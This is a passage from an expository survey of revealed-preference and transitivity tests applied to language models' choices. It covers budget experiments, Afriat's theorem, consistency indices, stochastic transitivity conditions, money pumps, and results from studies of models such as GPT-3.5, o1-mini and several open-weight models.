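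When analyzed separately, all eight conditions contained more contradiction than a single noisy ordering would produce. This held for all 27 reported combinations of model and item set. The excess was tiny for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and largest for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. Mixing prompts therefore does not explain the contradictions.

The effect of presentation order is harder to rule out this way, because within each condition a fixed list determines which member of a pair comes first. The same arrangement produced the false cycle in the alphabetical example. The pooled record balances the two orders but mixes the prompts. A stricter test would average the two orders separately for each prompt.

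The labels can also bias the choices. The published pseudocode assigns each pair its two letters once and keeps them in all eight conditions. If a model tends to choose the letter A, the item labelled A has an advantage in every condition, and reversing the order does not cancel it. Because the letters vary from pair to pair, this bias would add contradictions to the recorded choices. Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they replaced A and B with random labels, so the effect may be small, at least for investment choices. Drawing new letters for every query would remove it.

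### Six diagnostics for economic choices

Buchanan and Foster used first-token choices to study twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The models chose between investment portfolios described only by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The researchers showed that an AI model's choice probabilities exactly match those of a single-score model that adds an independent random number to each option's logit and picks the option with the highest total. Logits within one prompt always give an ordering, so the researchers looked for contradictions between prompts.

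| Diagnostic | What it checks | Prompts per open-weight model | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How much probability falls on the listed labels | 7,786 | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Whether A and B are equally likely when both describe the same portfolio | 170 | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Whether a portfolio with higher return and lower risk beats the other | 680 | 1.000 |
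| Transitivity | Whether a beats c when a beats b and b beats c | 1,080 | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | Whether a portfolio that improves gradually passes through a tie with a fixed rival | 660 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same after adding one that is worse than both | 930 | 0.122–0.920 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's transitivity score was well below those of the other eleven models. Buchanan and Foster conclude that coherence about economic content is separate from invariance to irrelevant features. The models rank portfolios consistently by return and risk, but their choice probabilities also depend on position and on irrelevant options. These influences affect the final choice more when the portfolios are close in attractiveness. The open-weight models picked the same position in both listing orders for none of the pairs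 in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14 percent of pairs that traded return against risk, and 42 percent of pairs designed to be equally attractive.

Part of the contrast comes from how the study scores each diagnostic. The scores for monotonicity, transitivity and continuity depend only on which option leads, after correction for position, while those for reflexivity and independence depend on the size of every shift. If an added option changes the log-odds by D, the independence score is 2/(1 + e^|D|), so a threefold change in the odds scores 0.5 even if the same option remains far ahead.

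The independence score partly measures how decisive a model is. Models whose logits respond strongly to return and risk can score lower simply because all their logit differences are larger. Gemma 4 31B had the strongest response and the lowest score, while Llama 3.1 8B had the weakest response and the highest score. The other open-weight models, except Gemma 2 9B, fell in order between them. When the researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to respond with strengths of 1, 2 and 4, the copies scored 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496.

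Better evidence that independence and transitivity are separate properties comes from training Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen attitude to risk. The researchers compared a basic training objective with one that also penalised sensitivity to position and to added options. In the more risk-averse version, the extra penalties raised independence from 0.587 to 0.800 but lowered transitivity from 0.999 to 0.958.

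### Adding an option to the menu

Independence is a stricter condition than the absence of menu dependence. If adding a third option changes the odds of choosing a over b from 9:1 to 3:1, independence fails, but a is still chosen more often than b. Independence can also fail when everyone has a stable ordering. Suppose half of all travellers prefer the car and half prefer the bus, and the only bus is red. If a blue bus is added and takes half the red bus's passengers, the odds of choosing the car over the red bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1, although no traveller's preference between car and bus has changed.

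Marketing researchers have long studied how adding an option can change the choice among the original ones. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two classic cases. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the originals makes that original more popular. In the compromise effect, an original option becomes more popular because the added one makes it look like a middle choice. PrefGraph gives an example that resembles a compromise effect, in which GPT-4o-mini screened a job applicant. The model chose "phone screen" over "hold", but chose "hold" when "auto-reject" was also available. The documentation doesn't mention shuffling the options. If they appeared in order of severity, "hold" was also in the middle of the list, and its position could explain the change.

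A better test controls for position and random variation. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran one on Jev, an online model that returns a probability for each option. In most items, Jev had to identify the intent behind a customer request, such as a message to a bank. The researchers first offered the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third label. They used both orders of the pair and all six orders of the triple. They also repeated queries, because Jev's answers vary between identical calls. To measure the third label's effect, they squared the change in the pair's log odds after adding it, then subtracted the part that random variation would produce, which they estimated from the repeated queries.

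Every kind of added label changed the odds. The typical change in log odds was between 0.20 and 0.52, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.2 to 1.7. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1 percent of the probability, had a measurable effect. In the banking data, adding a label that was not a paraphrase changed the top choice for 5 to 6 percent of all items, and for 14 to 16 percent of items where both original labels had been plausible.

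A label similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from the wrong answer, as in the red bus/blue bus example, and the researchers found no attraction effect. When they added a paraphrase of the wrong label, the correct label's probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640. Similar labels had a stronger effect when they came first in the list. The questions had correct answers, so the results may not carry over to choices between values.

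In another design, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) has Llama 3 models judge replies and compares how they rank A and B in the menu {A,B,C} with how they rank them in {A,B,D}. A and B are listed in the same order in both menus. Both menus have three options, so a difference in menu length cannot cause a reversal. Reversals count as menu dependence only if they are less frequent when the same menu is repeated.

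Asking about each option separately can also hide menu dependence that a model shows when it chooses from a list. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, adding labels had almost no effect on the answers. But taking the label with the highest probability of "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than offering the labels together.

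## Testing fixed choices and measuring the inconsistency

The simplest record has one answer per menu. To get that answer, a tester can ask each question once at a temperature of zero, or ask it many times and keep the most frequent answer. The tester then checks whether any single ordering explains all the answers. If none does, the next step is to measure how far the record is from fitting one.

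### Cycles in a graph of choices

Choices can be drawn as a graph with a point for each option and, for each menu, an arrow from the option picked to every option passed over. If there are no ties, the choices are rationalisable exactly when no route along the arrows returns to its start. In the running example, the assistant's answers to the three pairs give arrows from a to b, from b to c and from c to a. Its pick of c from the full menu adds an arrow from c to b and repeats the one from c to a. One route goes from a to b to c and back to a, and another goes from b to c and back to b, so no ordering without ties can rationalise these choices.

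If an ordering explains the picks, every arrow points from a higher option to a lower one, so following the arrows can never lead back to the starting option. Conversely, if there is no cycle, some option has no arrow pointing to it. Otherwise one could follow arrows backwards forever and, with finitely many options, would eventually revisit one, which would make a cycle. An option with no arrow pointing to it can go at the top of the ordering. Removing it and its arrows leaves a smaller graph that also has no cycle, so the same step can be repeated until every option is placed. The resulting ordering explains every pick, because each picked option is placed above the options it beat.

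This check works on incomplete records, unlike the weak axiom. Dean's record of three pairs passes the weak axiom, but its arrows form a cycle. The check is also fast because each pair adds only one arrow.

If the record covers every pair, any longer cycle contains three options that form a cycle themselves. For example, suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle, and if a beats c, then a, c and d form one. The tester therefore only has to check groups of three.

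### Choices under a budget

In a budget experiment, the chooser spends a fixed number of points on several goods, whose prices change from round to round. The quantities chosen make up a bundle. Each choice gives more information than a pick from a short menu, because the chooser selects one bundle over every other bundle the points could have bought.

Suppose an assistant has 100 points in each of two rounds to spend on meat and tomatoes.

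| Round | Price of meat | Price of tomatoes | Bundle bought | Cost of the other round's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 meat, 40 tomatoes | 45 × 1 + 10 × 2 = 65 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 45 meat, 10 tomatoes | 20 × 2 + 40 × 1 = 80 |

Each bundle cost exactly 100 points in the round when the assistant bought it. In round 1 it could have bought the second bundle and had 35 points left to spend on more of both goods. In round 2 it could have bought the first bundle and had 20 points left. If more is better, the first choice implies that the assistant ranks the first bundle above the second, and the second choice implies the reverse.

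The generalised axiom of revealed preference extends this comparison to any number of rounds. Here pᵢ·x is the cost of bundle x at the prices of round i, and xᵢ is the bundle bought in that round. If pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ, the chooser could have afforded xⱼ, so xᵢ ranks at least as high as xⱼ. If pᵢ·xⱼ < pᵢ·xᵢ, the chooser could have bought xⱼ and something extra, so xᵢ ranks strictly higher. Choices violate the axiom if these comparisons form a cycle that contains a strict one. A cycle with no strict comparison is allowed, because the bundles may all be tied.

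The assumption that more is better is needed here, because it rules out the total indifference that would explain any record.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the axiom is also sufficient. If a finite record satisfies it, some utility function explains every choice, and that function can always be continuous, increasing and concave, which roughly means that extra units add less and less. The theorem turns the search for such a function into a search for two numbers per round: uᵢ, the utility of the bundle bought, and λᵢ, a positive number for the value of one more point. For every two rounds, they must satisfy

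uⱼ − uᵢ ≤ λᵢ(pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ).

For the assistant's two rounds, the conditions are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −35λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −20λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −35λ₁ − 20λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Suppose the assistant buys 20 meat and 60 tomatoes in round 2 instead. That bundle would have cost 140 points in round 1, so the first choice doesn't show how the assistant ranks it against the round 1 bundle. The conditions become u₂ − u₁ ≤ 40λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −20λ₂, which both hold when u₁ = 0, u₂ = 20 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. Afriat's method then gives a utility function for m units of meat and t of tomatoes, the smaller of m + 2t − 100 and 2m + t − 80. The highest utility that 100 points can buy is 0 in round 1 and 20 in round 2, and the assistant's bundles reach those values. Other numbers would also satisfy the conditions, so the record does not determine which utility function is right.

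### How severe a violation is

A record with one slip fails these tests just as a record with hundreds does, so economists also measure the size of the failure.

The Houtman–Maks index is based on the fewest observations a tester must delete for the rest to fit one ordering. In the running example, that number is one out of four. Deleting the pick of b from {b,c} leaves three answers that fit the ordering c, a, b. In the budget example, deleting either round is enough. The index is easy to understand, but no known method finds the smallest deletion quickly for every large record, and a small contradiction counts as much as a large one.

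Afriat's efficiency index, usually called the critical cost efficiency index, measures the size of the contradictions. A choice counts as evidence against another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most a fraction e of what the chooser spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which no contradictions remain. In the budget example, the comparison from round 2 drops out once e falls below 0.80, while the one from round 1 would remain until e fell below 0.65. Removing either comparison breaks the cycle, so the index is 0.80. A score of 1 means there are no contradictions, except in some cases involving exact ties.

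The money pump index is the profit a trader could make, divided by the trader's sales. The trader buys the second bundle at round 1 prices for 65 points and sells it to the assistant at round 2 prices for 100. The trader also buys the first bundle at round 2 prices for 80 points and sells it to the assistant at round 1 prices for 100. The profit is 55 points on sales of 200, so the index is 0.275. A record with several cycles has an index for each cycle, and a researcher has to choose whether to report the average or an extreme.

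The three measures can disagree. The table applies them to five pairs of rounds with the same prices and budgets as before.

| Meat and tomatoes, round 1 | Meat and tomatoes, round 2 | Rounds to delete | Efficiency index | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40 | 45, 10 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.275 |
| 20, 40 | 40, 20 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 32, 34 | 34, 32 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 20, 40 | 33⅓, 33⅓ | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
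| 100, 0 | 0, 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first two records have the same efficiency index because it depends only on the comparison that is easiest to break in each cycle. In the fourth record, the second bundle costs exactly 100 points at round 1 prices. The slightest reduction in e removes that comparison, so the efficiency index is 1 even though the record violates the axiom. Andrews proves that this almost never happens if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range, the chooser spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on that round's prices and income. The money pump index detects the violation, but it can also change abruptly. If the assistant buys slightly more tomato and less meat in round 2, the second bundle becomes unaffordable in round 1, and the money pump index drops from 0.10 to zero.

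Economists often read an efficiency index of 0.80 as a sign that the chooser wasted up to 20 percent of its budget. Federico Echenique, who helped devise the money pump index, disputed this reading in a 2021 note, *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*. He also argued that a person with less stable preferences can score better than a person with more stable ones. The last record in the table shows an extreme case, a chooser who wants only meat in round 1 and only tomatoes in round 2. Its tastes have completely reversed, yet it scores a perfect 1 because it happened to want the cheap good each time. The chooser in the third record may have changed its tastes only slightly, and it scores lower. Calling the money wasted is also awkward, because money is wasted only relative to some goal, and a chooser without a single ordering may not have one.

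The index is also highly sensitive to how researchers set up the measurement, according to work by Nitsch and colleagues cited in *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026). Scores from experiments with different goods, prices or numbers of rounds are therefore hard to compare.

### Whether a random chooser would fail

Passing a test means little if almost any chooser would pass it. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a chooser who does not follow an ordering, and the usual benchmark is a chooser who picks at random. With three options, six of the 24 possible records follow an ordering, so a random chooser passes a quarter of the time. With four options, there are six pairs, four triples and one menu of four, which allow 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 records, and only 24 of these follow an ordering.

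| Options | Random chooser passes on pairs alone | Random chooser passes on all menus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| 4 | 24 of 64 (37.5%) | 24 of 20,736 (0.12%) |

Pairs alone become a demanding test as the list grows. With ten options, a random chooser passes about once in ten million attempts.

In budget experiments, power depends on how the budgets overlap. With the prices above, a random chooser has a one in three chance of picking a round 1 bundle that is cheaper in round 2, and the same chance of picking a round 2 bundle that is cheaper in round 1. A violation requires both, so a two-round test catches the random chooser only one time in nine. Twenty-five rounds contain 300 pairs, so a random chooser is far less likely to pass by luck. But if the experimenter keeps the prices fixed and varies only the number of points, a chooser who always spends everything cannot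 fail the test.

A budget test that reliably detects random choice can still miss an assistant that follows a simple rule. An assistant that spends all its points on meat in every round passes any budget test, and so does one that always spends half its points on each good. A tester has to look at the choices themselves to see whether a pass reflects anything about the goods.

### GPT-3.5 and the two-good experiments

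Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first budget test of a language model. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, 25 rounds with 100 points each and randomly drawn prices. The two goods were risky assets, payments today and in a month, payments to itself and to another person, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each of the four versions 100 times, for 10,000 choices in all, and gave the same tasks to a representative sample of Americans. (They split the 347 participants between this condition and two others.)

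| Goods | GPT-3.5 sessions without a violation | GPT-3.5 mean efficiency | Human mean efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Payments now and later | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Payments to self and other | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 |

GPT-3.5 was also more consistent than the human participants by the Houtman–Maks and money pump indices. The test had ample power to detect random choice, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated the axiom. The model varied its purchases with prices, buying relatively less of a good as its relative price rose. The rank correlations were between −0.95 and −0.99, compared with −0.67 to −0.83 for the human participants.

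It is less certain whether the model's choices reflect anything about the goods. Chen and colleagues fitted utility functions with two parameters, one for the weight on the first good and one for how readily the chooser substitutes one good for the other. For GPT-3.5, the weights lay between 0.501 and 0.512 and the substitution parameters between 0.466 and 0.520 across all four kinds of goods. When both parameters are one half, the best rule is to divide spending in inverse proportion to the prices. For example, if the prices are 1 and 2, two thirds of the points go to the cheaper good. GPT-3.5 apparently treated money next month and tomatoes in nearly the same way. It may have applied one sensible formula to any two goods, and testing the axiom cannot distinguish such a formula from a set of preferences.

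The model stopped following the formula when the researchers made small changes to the question. The original question gave prices as "1 point = X units". When the researchers wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead, the budgets were identical, but mean efficiency fell to 0.901 for risky assets, 0.884 for payments now and later, 0.698 for payments to self and other, and 0.894 for food. The model also nearly stopped responding to prices in two of the four versions, and when dividing money with another person it tended to buy more of whichever good was more expensive. Offering 11 bundles from each budget line instead of a free choice lowered the means to between 0.780 and 0.908. Human consistency also fell, but by less. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, choosing an equal split when the prices looked unfamiliar and the first or last option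 when it had a list.

The two-good design also cannot test for contradictions that appear only across three or more rounds. With two goods, whenever a chain of rounds contains a contradiction, two of those rounds also contradict each other directly. Choices can be consistent between every two rounds but contradictory across a longer chain only when there are more than two goods.

### Moral questions as budgets

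Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the method to ethics. In October 2024, 39 models answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 5, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, or to use personal data without consent for a large benefit to society. Each model first answered freely, then completed 160 rounds in which it picked from a restricted menu, a numbered list of complete sets of five answers. Seror built the menus to resemble budgets, with answers replacing quantities of goods, so that the generalised axiom applies.

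The models do not satisfy the axiom strictly, so Seror tested whether they came closer to it than random choices would. For each model, he generated 1,000 records of random picks from the same menus and computed the same consistency index for each record. Two models were more consistent than 99 percent of their random records, seven were more consistent than 95 percent, and nine were more consistent than 90 percent. The seven include GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Seror concludes that at least one model from each major developer acted as if it were nearly maximising a stable moral utility function.

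That reading is generous, because 30 of the 39 models could not be told apart from random choosers even at the loosest threshold, and a model can beat 95 percent of its random records while still making many contradictory choices. Some of the models did have a pattern, since seven passed the 95 percent mark and only about two would have done so by luck if all 39 had picked at random. The format may be one reason for the weak results, since the sample request lists 100 sets of answers and models compare long lists poorly. Some models also denied having any preference, and Mistral Medium once noted that its pick was "just a random selection".

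### Assigned roles

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, tested whether a professional role changes consistency in budget choices. Wen assigned the roles to OpenAI's o1-mini through the introductory instructions, without additional training. Each agent had 100 sessions of 25 rounds, with 100 points to divide between two goods in each round.

| Agent | Violations reported | Mean efficiency |
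|---|---|---|
| No special role | 99 | 0.916 |
| No special role, second run | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

Wen concludes that specialisation conflicts with economic rationality. Efficiency scores do fall steeply with specialisation, and telling a model to act as an economist made its choices less consistent by the standard economists use. But the agent without a role already had 99 violations in its first run, more than the biotechnology expert. If the figures are right, roles made the violations much larger but not more frequent.

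The figures are open to doubt. Two runs of the agent without a role differ by 29 violations, so much of the variation has nothing to do with roles. The paper also gives Chen and colleagues' mean efficiency for GPT-3.5 as 0.873, although the lowest mean they reported is 0.997. The score of 0.127 is extraordinarily low. Two rounds could produce it only if the price of each good changed about eightfold and an agent that spent its whole budget put nearly all of it into whichever good was expensive at the time. Misread prices or wrongly recorded answers are much more likely explanations than concern for laboratory safety.

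### Later models and harder tests

Newer models do not reliably score higher on efficiency. LIRIS, a French computer science laboratory, published efficiency scores alongside its code, but without peer review. GPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 all scored 1.0. Llama 3 ranged from 0.2 to 0.74, and the DeepSeek-R1 entry with no stated size ranged from 0.15 to 0.83. Even a perfect score can come from following a fixed rule for dividing points.

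Tests of pairwise choices also give mixed results. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the standard axioms for choices between gambles, with fewer violations in models that used more reasoning. Liu and colleagues found the opposite effect with summaries, so reasoning may make choices more consistent where a calculation settles the answer and less consistent where it brings in new standards. Andrews also describes a disagreement about scale. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported that larger models largely satisfy the axioms, but Ajayi and colleagues (2026) found substantial incoherence in stress tests.

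People contradict themselves more in budget tests with more goods and rounds, which suggests that the early scores for GPT-3.5 overstated its consistency. Aguiar and Kashaev analysed an experiment in which 154 people divided 100 points among three goods at 50 sets of prices. Only 20 satisfied the generalised axiom, and the mean efficiency was 0.870. People in the study by Chen and colleagues averaged between 0.963 and 0.985 with two goods and 25 rounds. Andrews also suggests that budget tests of language models may reveal more with more goods and rounds.

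Another demanding test is to ask for the same preference in two ways. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, reports 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The questions used 28 pairs of gambles, and each model answered at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. In the post's example, a business has one sales lead with an 80 percent chance of a $300 job and another with a 20 percent chance of a $1,400 job. When asked which lead to call first, the model recommends the safer one. When asked in a separate session how much the business should be willing to sell each lead for, it puts the higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it preference reversal.

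### Extracting money from a cycle

A preference reversal can cost the business money. Suppose the model sets a minimum selling price of $260 for the risky lead and $230 for the safe one, but picks the safe lead when choosing between them. A trader offers the safe lead in exchange for the risky one, and the model accepts. The trader then buys back the safe lead for $230, so the business has given up the risky lead for $30 less than the model's minimum price.

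A simple preference cycle works the same way. Suppose an AI agent manages a firm's contracts and prefers contract a to b, b to c, and c to a, each strongly enough to pay a dollar for the exchange. It starts with b and pays a trader a dollar to swap it for a, another dollar to swap a for c, and a third to swap c for b. It now holds b again and is three dollars poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump, and they have used it for decades to argue that a rational agent must have transitive preferences.

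Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) applied the idea to language models in the conference paper *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*. According to Andrews's summary, they observed that intransitive preferences in these models let an outsider construct sequences of trades that extract value, and proposed correcting the outputs afterwards. The summary gives no amounts. A recorded cycle is weaker evidence than a completed series of trades, because a model that picks a over b in a questionnaire may still decline to pay to exchange b for a.

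An agent that looks ahead can avoid the simple pump. Suppose the agent with the contracts knows that the three offers will come in that order, and that refusing one ends the series. If it accepts the first two, it will also accept the third and end up with b and three dollars less. It would rather keep a after one payment, so it refuses the second offer. It also prefers a for one dollar to b, so by its own preferences it has lost nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that foresight blocks the standard version, but argues that other versions work against agents who use foresight. Another objection is that an agent could make a plan and stick to it, but Gustafsson argues that this solution has its own problems when stated in detail. A language model that handles each offer in a fresh conversation has neither a plan nor a memory of earlier trades, so even the simple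 pump could work.

*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, a philosophy paper, argues that any system that predicts the next word must have intransitive preferences when prompted to choose between actions, and can therefore always be exploited by a money pump. Buchanan and Foster's perfect transitivity scores for some models do not refute this, because a finite set of questions may miss the cycles. But the scores do suggest that a trader might struggle to find a cycle in simple economic choices.

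*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes between lacking a utility function and being exploitable. The classic theorem on expected utility shows that preferences which satisfy certain axioms have a utility function. The claim that violators will lose money needs a separate argument with its own assumptions. Afriat's theorem doesn't cover exploitation either. An efficiency index of 0.80 establishes that no utility function fits the choices, but whether anyone can profit from them depends on what trades the system may make, whether it remembers them, and whether a trader can find the cycle.

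The equivalent of a money pump for forecasts is a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5, a bettor can sell it a ticket on each outcome for $0.60 and $0.50. The bettor collects $1.10 and pays out $1 on whichever ticket wins, keeping ten cents. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, computed the largest guaranteed profit against models' forecasts of events built from stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. These results concern probabilities rather than rankings of options, but Chen and colleagues also saw sensitivity to irrelevant wording when they rewrote the prices.

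## Testing choices that vary between runs

A record with one answer per menu doesn't show how close each choice was. An assistant that picks draft reply a over b in 51 of 100 runs has the same majority answer as one that picks a every time. Choice probabilities distinguish the two, but the tester then has to decide how much an assistant's choices can vary before they no longer follow an ordering.

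Researchers have argued over this for decades in studies of people's choices. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individual people was still lacking. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani write in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2023) that experiments have regularly documented violations of transitivity. Both statements can be true, because random variation alone can produce a cycle in someone's choices even when their underlying preferences are transitive.

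### Weak, strong and triangle conditions

Weak stochastic transitivity applies the ordinary definition of transitivity to majority choices. If p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least one half, then p(x,z) must be too. A record of all pairs satisfies this condition exactly when some ordering, possibly with ties, agrees with every majority choice.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least one half, then p(x,z) is at least as large as the larger of the two. Every single-score model satisfies it, because the lead of x over z is the sum of the leads of x over y and y over z, and a larger lead never lowers the choice probability. For example, if p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both 0.7 in a Bradley–Terry model, p(x,z) is about 0.84.

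Some records obey the strong form even though no single-score model fits them. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the single-score models as a subclass of the strong form, called linear stochastic transitivity. Suppose p(a,b) = 0.8, p(b,c) = 0.6, p(c,d) = 0.6, p(a,c) = 0.8, p(b,d) = 0.9 and p(a,d) = 0.95. Every set of three options obeys the strong form. In a single-score model, p(a,b) > p(c,d) means that a's score minus b's is larger than c's score minus d's. Adding b's score minus c's to both differences shows that a's score minus c's is larger than b's score minus d's. The model therefore needs p(a,c) to be at least p(b,d), but p(a,c) is 0.8 and p(b,d) is 0.9.

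General random utility models allow more variation, because each choice follows an ordering drawn at random from a fixed distribution over orderings. They all obey the triangle condition:

p(x,y) + p(y,z) + p(z,x) ≤ 2.

No ordering can rank x above y, y above z and z above x, so each ordering agrees with at most two of these three comparisons. The sum of the three probabilities is the average number of agreements over the orderings drawn, so it cannot exceed 2. The same argument applies to the reverse cycle, so the sum must also be at least 1. With up to five options, any record that satisfies both bounds for every set of three fits some distribution over orderings. With six or more, a tester needs to check further conditions.

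A record can pass the weak form and fail the triangle condition, or the reverse. Suppose p(x,y) = p(y,z) = 0.95 and p(x,z) = 0.6. The majority choices follow the ordering x, y, z, so the record passes the weak form. But at most 5 percent of the orderings drawn can put y above x, and at most 5 percent can put z above y. The remaining orderings, at least 90 percent, must put x above z, so p(x,z) would have to be at least 0.9, and the record fails the triangle condition. The three equal groups of voters satisfy the triangle condition, because their probabilities add up to exactly 2, but their majority choices form a cycle.

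| p(x,y) | p(y,z) | p(x,z) | Weak form | Strong form | Triangle condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.84 | passes | passes | passes |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | passes | fails | passes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | passes | fails | fails |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | fails | fails | passes |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | fails | fails | fails |

A set of three options that obeys the strong form always passes the other two tests as well.

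### Two meanings of "random utility"

The term "random utility model" can be confusing because it has a narrow and a general sense. Chawla and colleagues use it only for single-score models, and Buchanan and Foster use it in nearly the same way in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. In the general sense, the options' utilities can vary from one choice to the next in any way, including together, as long as ties have probability zero. Each draw of utilities orders the options, so the model amounts to a distribution over orderings. Single-score models are the special case in which the variation is independent across options and has the same distribution for each.

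Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy the strong form, which is true only in their narrow sense of the term. The voting example is a general random utility model and fails even the weak form. The explanation they propose, a mixture of several orderings, also belongs to the general class, so it must satisfy the triangle condition. If the sum for any three options exceeded 2 by more than sampling error allows, no mixture of orderings could explain the choices.

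### A test on fifty options

Chawla and colleagues tested whether single-score models could account for their seven open-weight models' choices among cities, isotopes, jokes and people in moral dilemmas. Limited samples alone produce some violations of the strong form, so their four-step test checks whether there were more violations than limited samples would explain.

1. Compute each item's Borda count against the other 49 items.
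2. Take every set of three items in order of their Borda counts, i, j, k, and measure the deficit. This is the amount by which p(i,k) falls short of the larger of p(i,j) and p(j,k), or zero if it does not fall short. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6 have a deficit of 0.35. The test statistic is the average deficit over all sets of three.
3. Fit a null model, which represents what a single-score model would produce. In this model, p(i,j) depends only on the gap between the two Borda counts. The fitted curve may have any shape as long as it equals one half at a gap of zero and never falls as the gap grows.
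4. Simulate 1,000 new records from the null model, with as many runs per pair as in the real data, and compute the average deficit of each. This procedure is called a bootstrap. The share of simulated records whose deficit is at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

In the pooled data, the researchers rejected the null model for nearly every combination of model and task. They then repeated the procedure within each of the eight combinations of prompt and presentation order. The table gives the median excess across those eight conditions. The excess is the observed average deficit minus the average in the simulated records, in percentage points.

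| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 | 8.6 | 0.02 | not reported |

The moral dilemmas produced the largest excess for every model except Qwen 2.5 14B. An average of 9 points is substantial, because the many sets of three that obey the condition count as zero. Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of an excess, since most of the tests reached the smallest p-value that 1,000 simulations can give, and even the excess of 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations was significant.

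The violations are also unevenly spread. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's comparisons of cities, 13.8 percent of the sets of three that include Denver violate the strong form, compared with an average of 5.7 percent. An appendix gives the model's overall violation rate on this task as 42 percent, presumably counted differently. One example from the moral dilemmas is a full cycle. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B picks a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman, by a wide margin, over the athlete.

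Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, study systems that ask a language model how much a particular person would pay for things. They find that no single utility function faithfully summarises the judgements. If the model's answers are $30 for one item and $20 for another, that person should be indifferent between the first item and the second item plus $10. This requirement is stricter than transitivity, since the amounts can be inconsistent even when the model's ranking of the items is consistent.

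### What the null model leaves open

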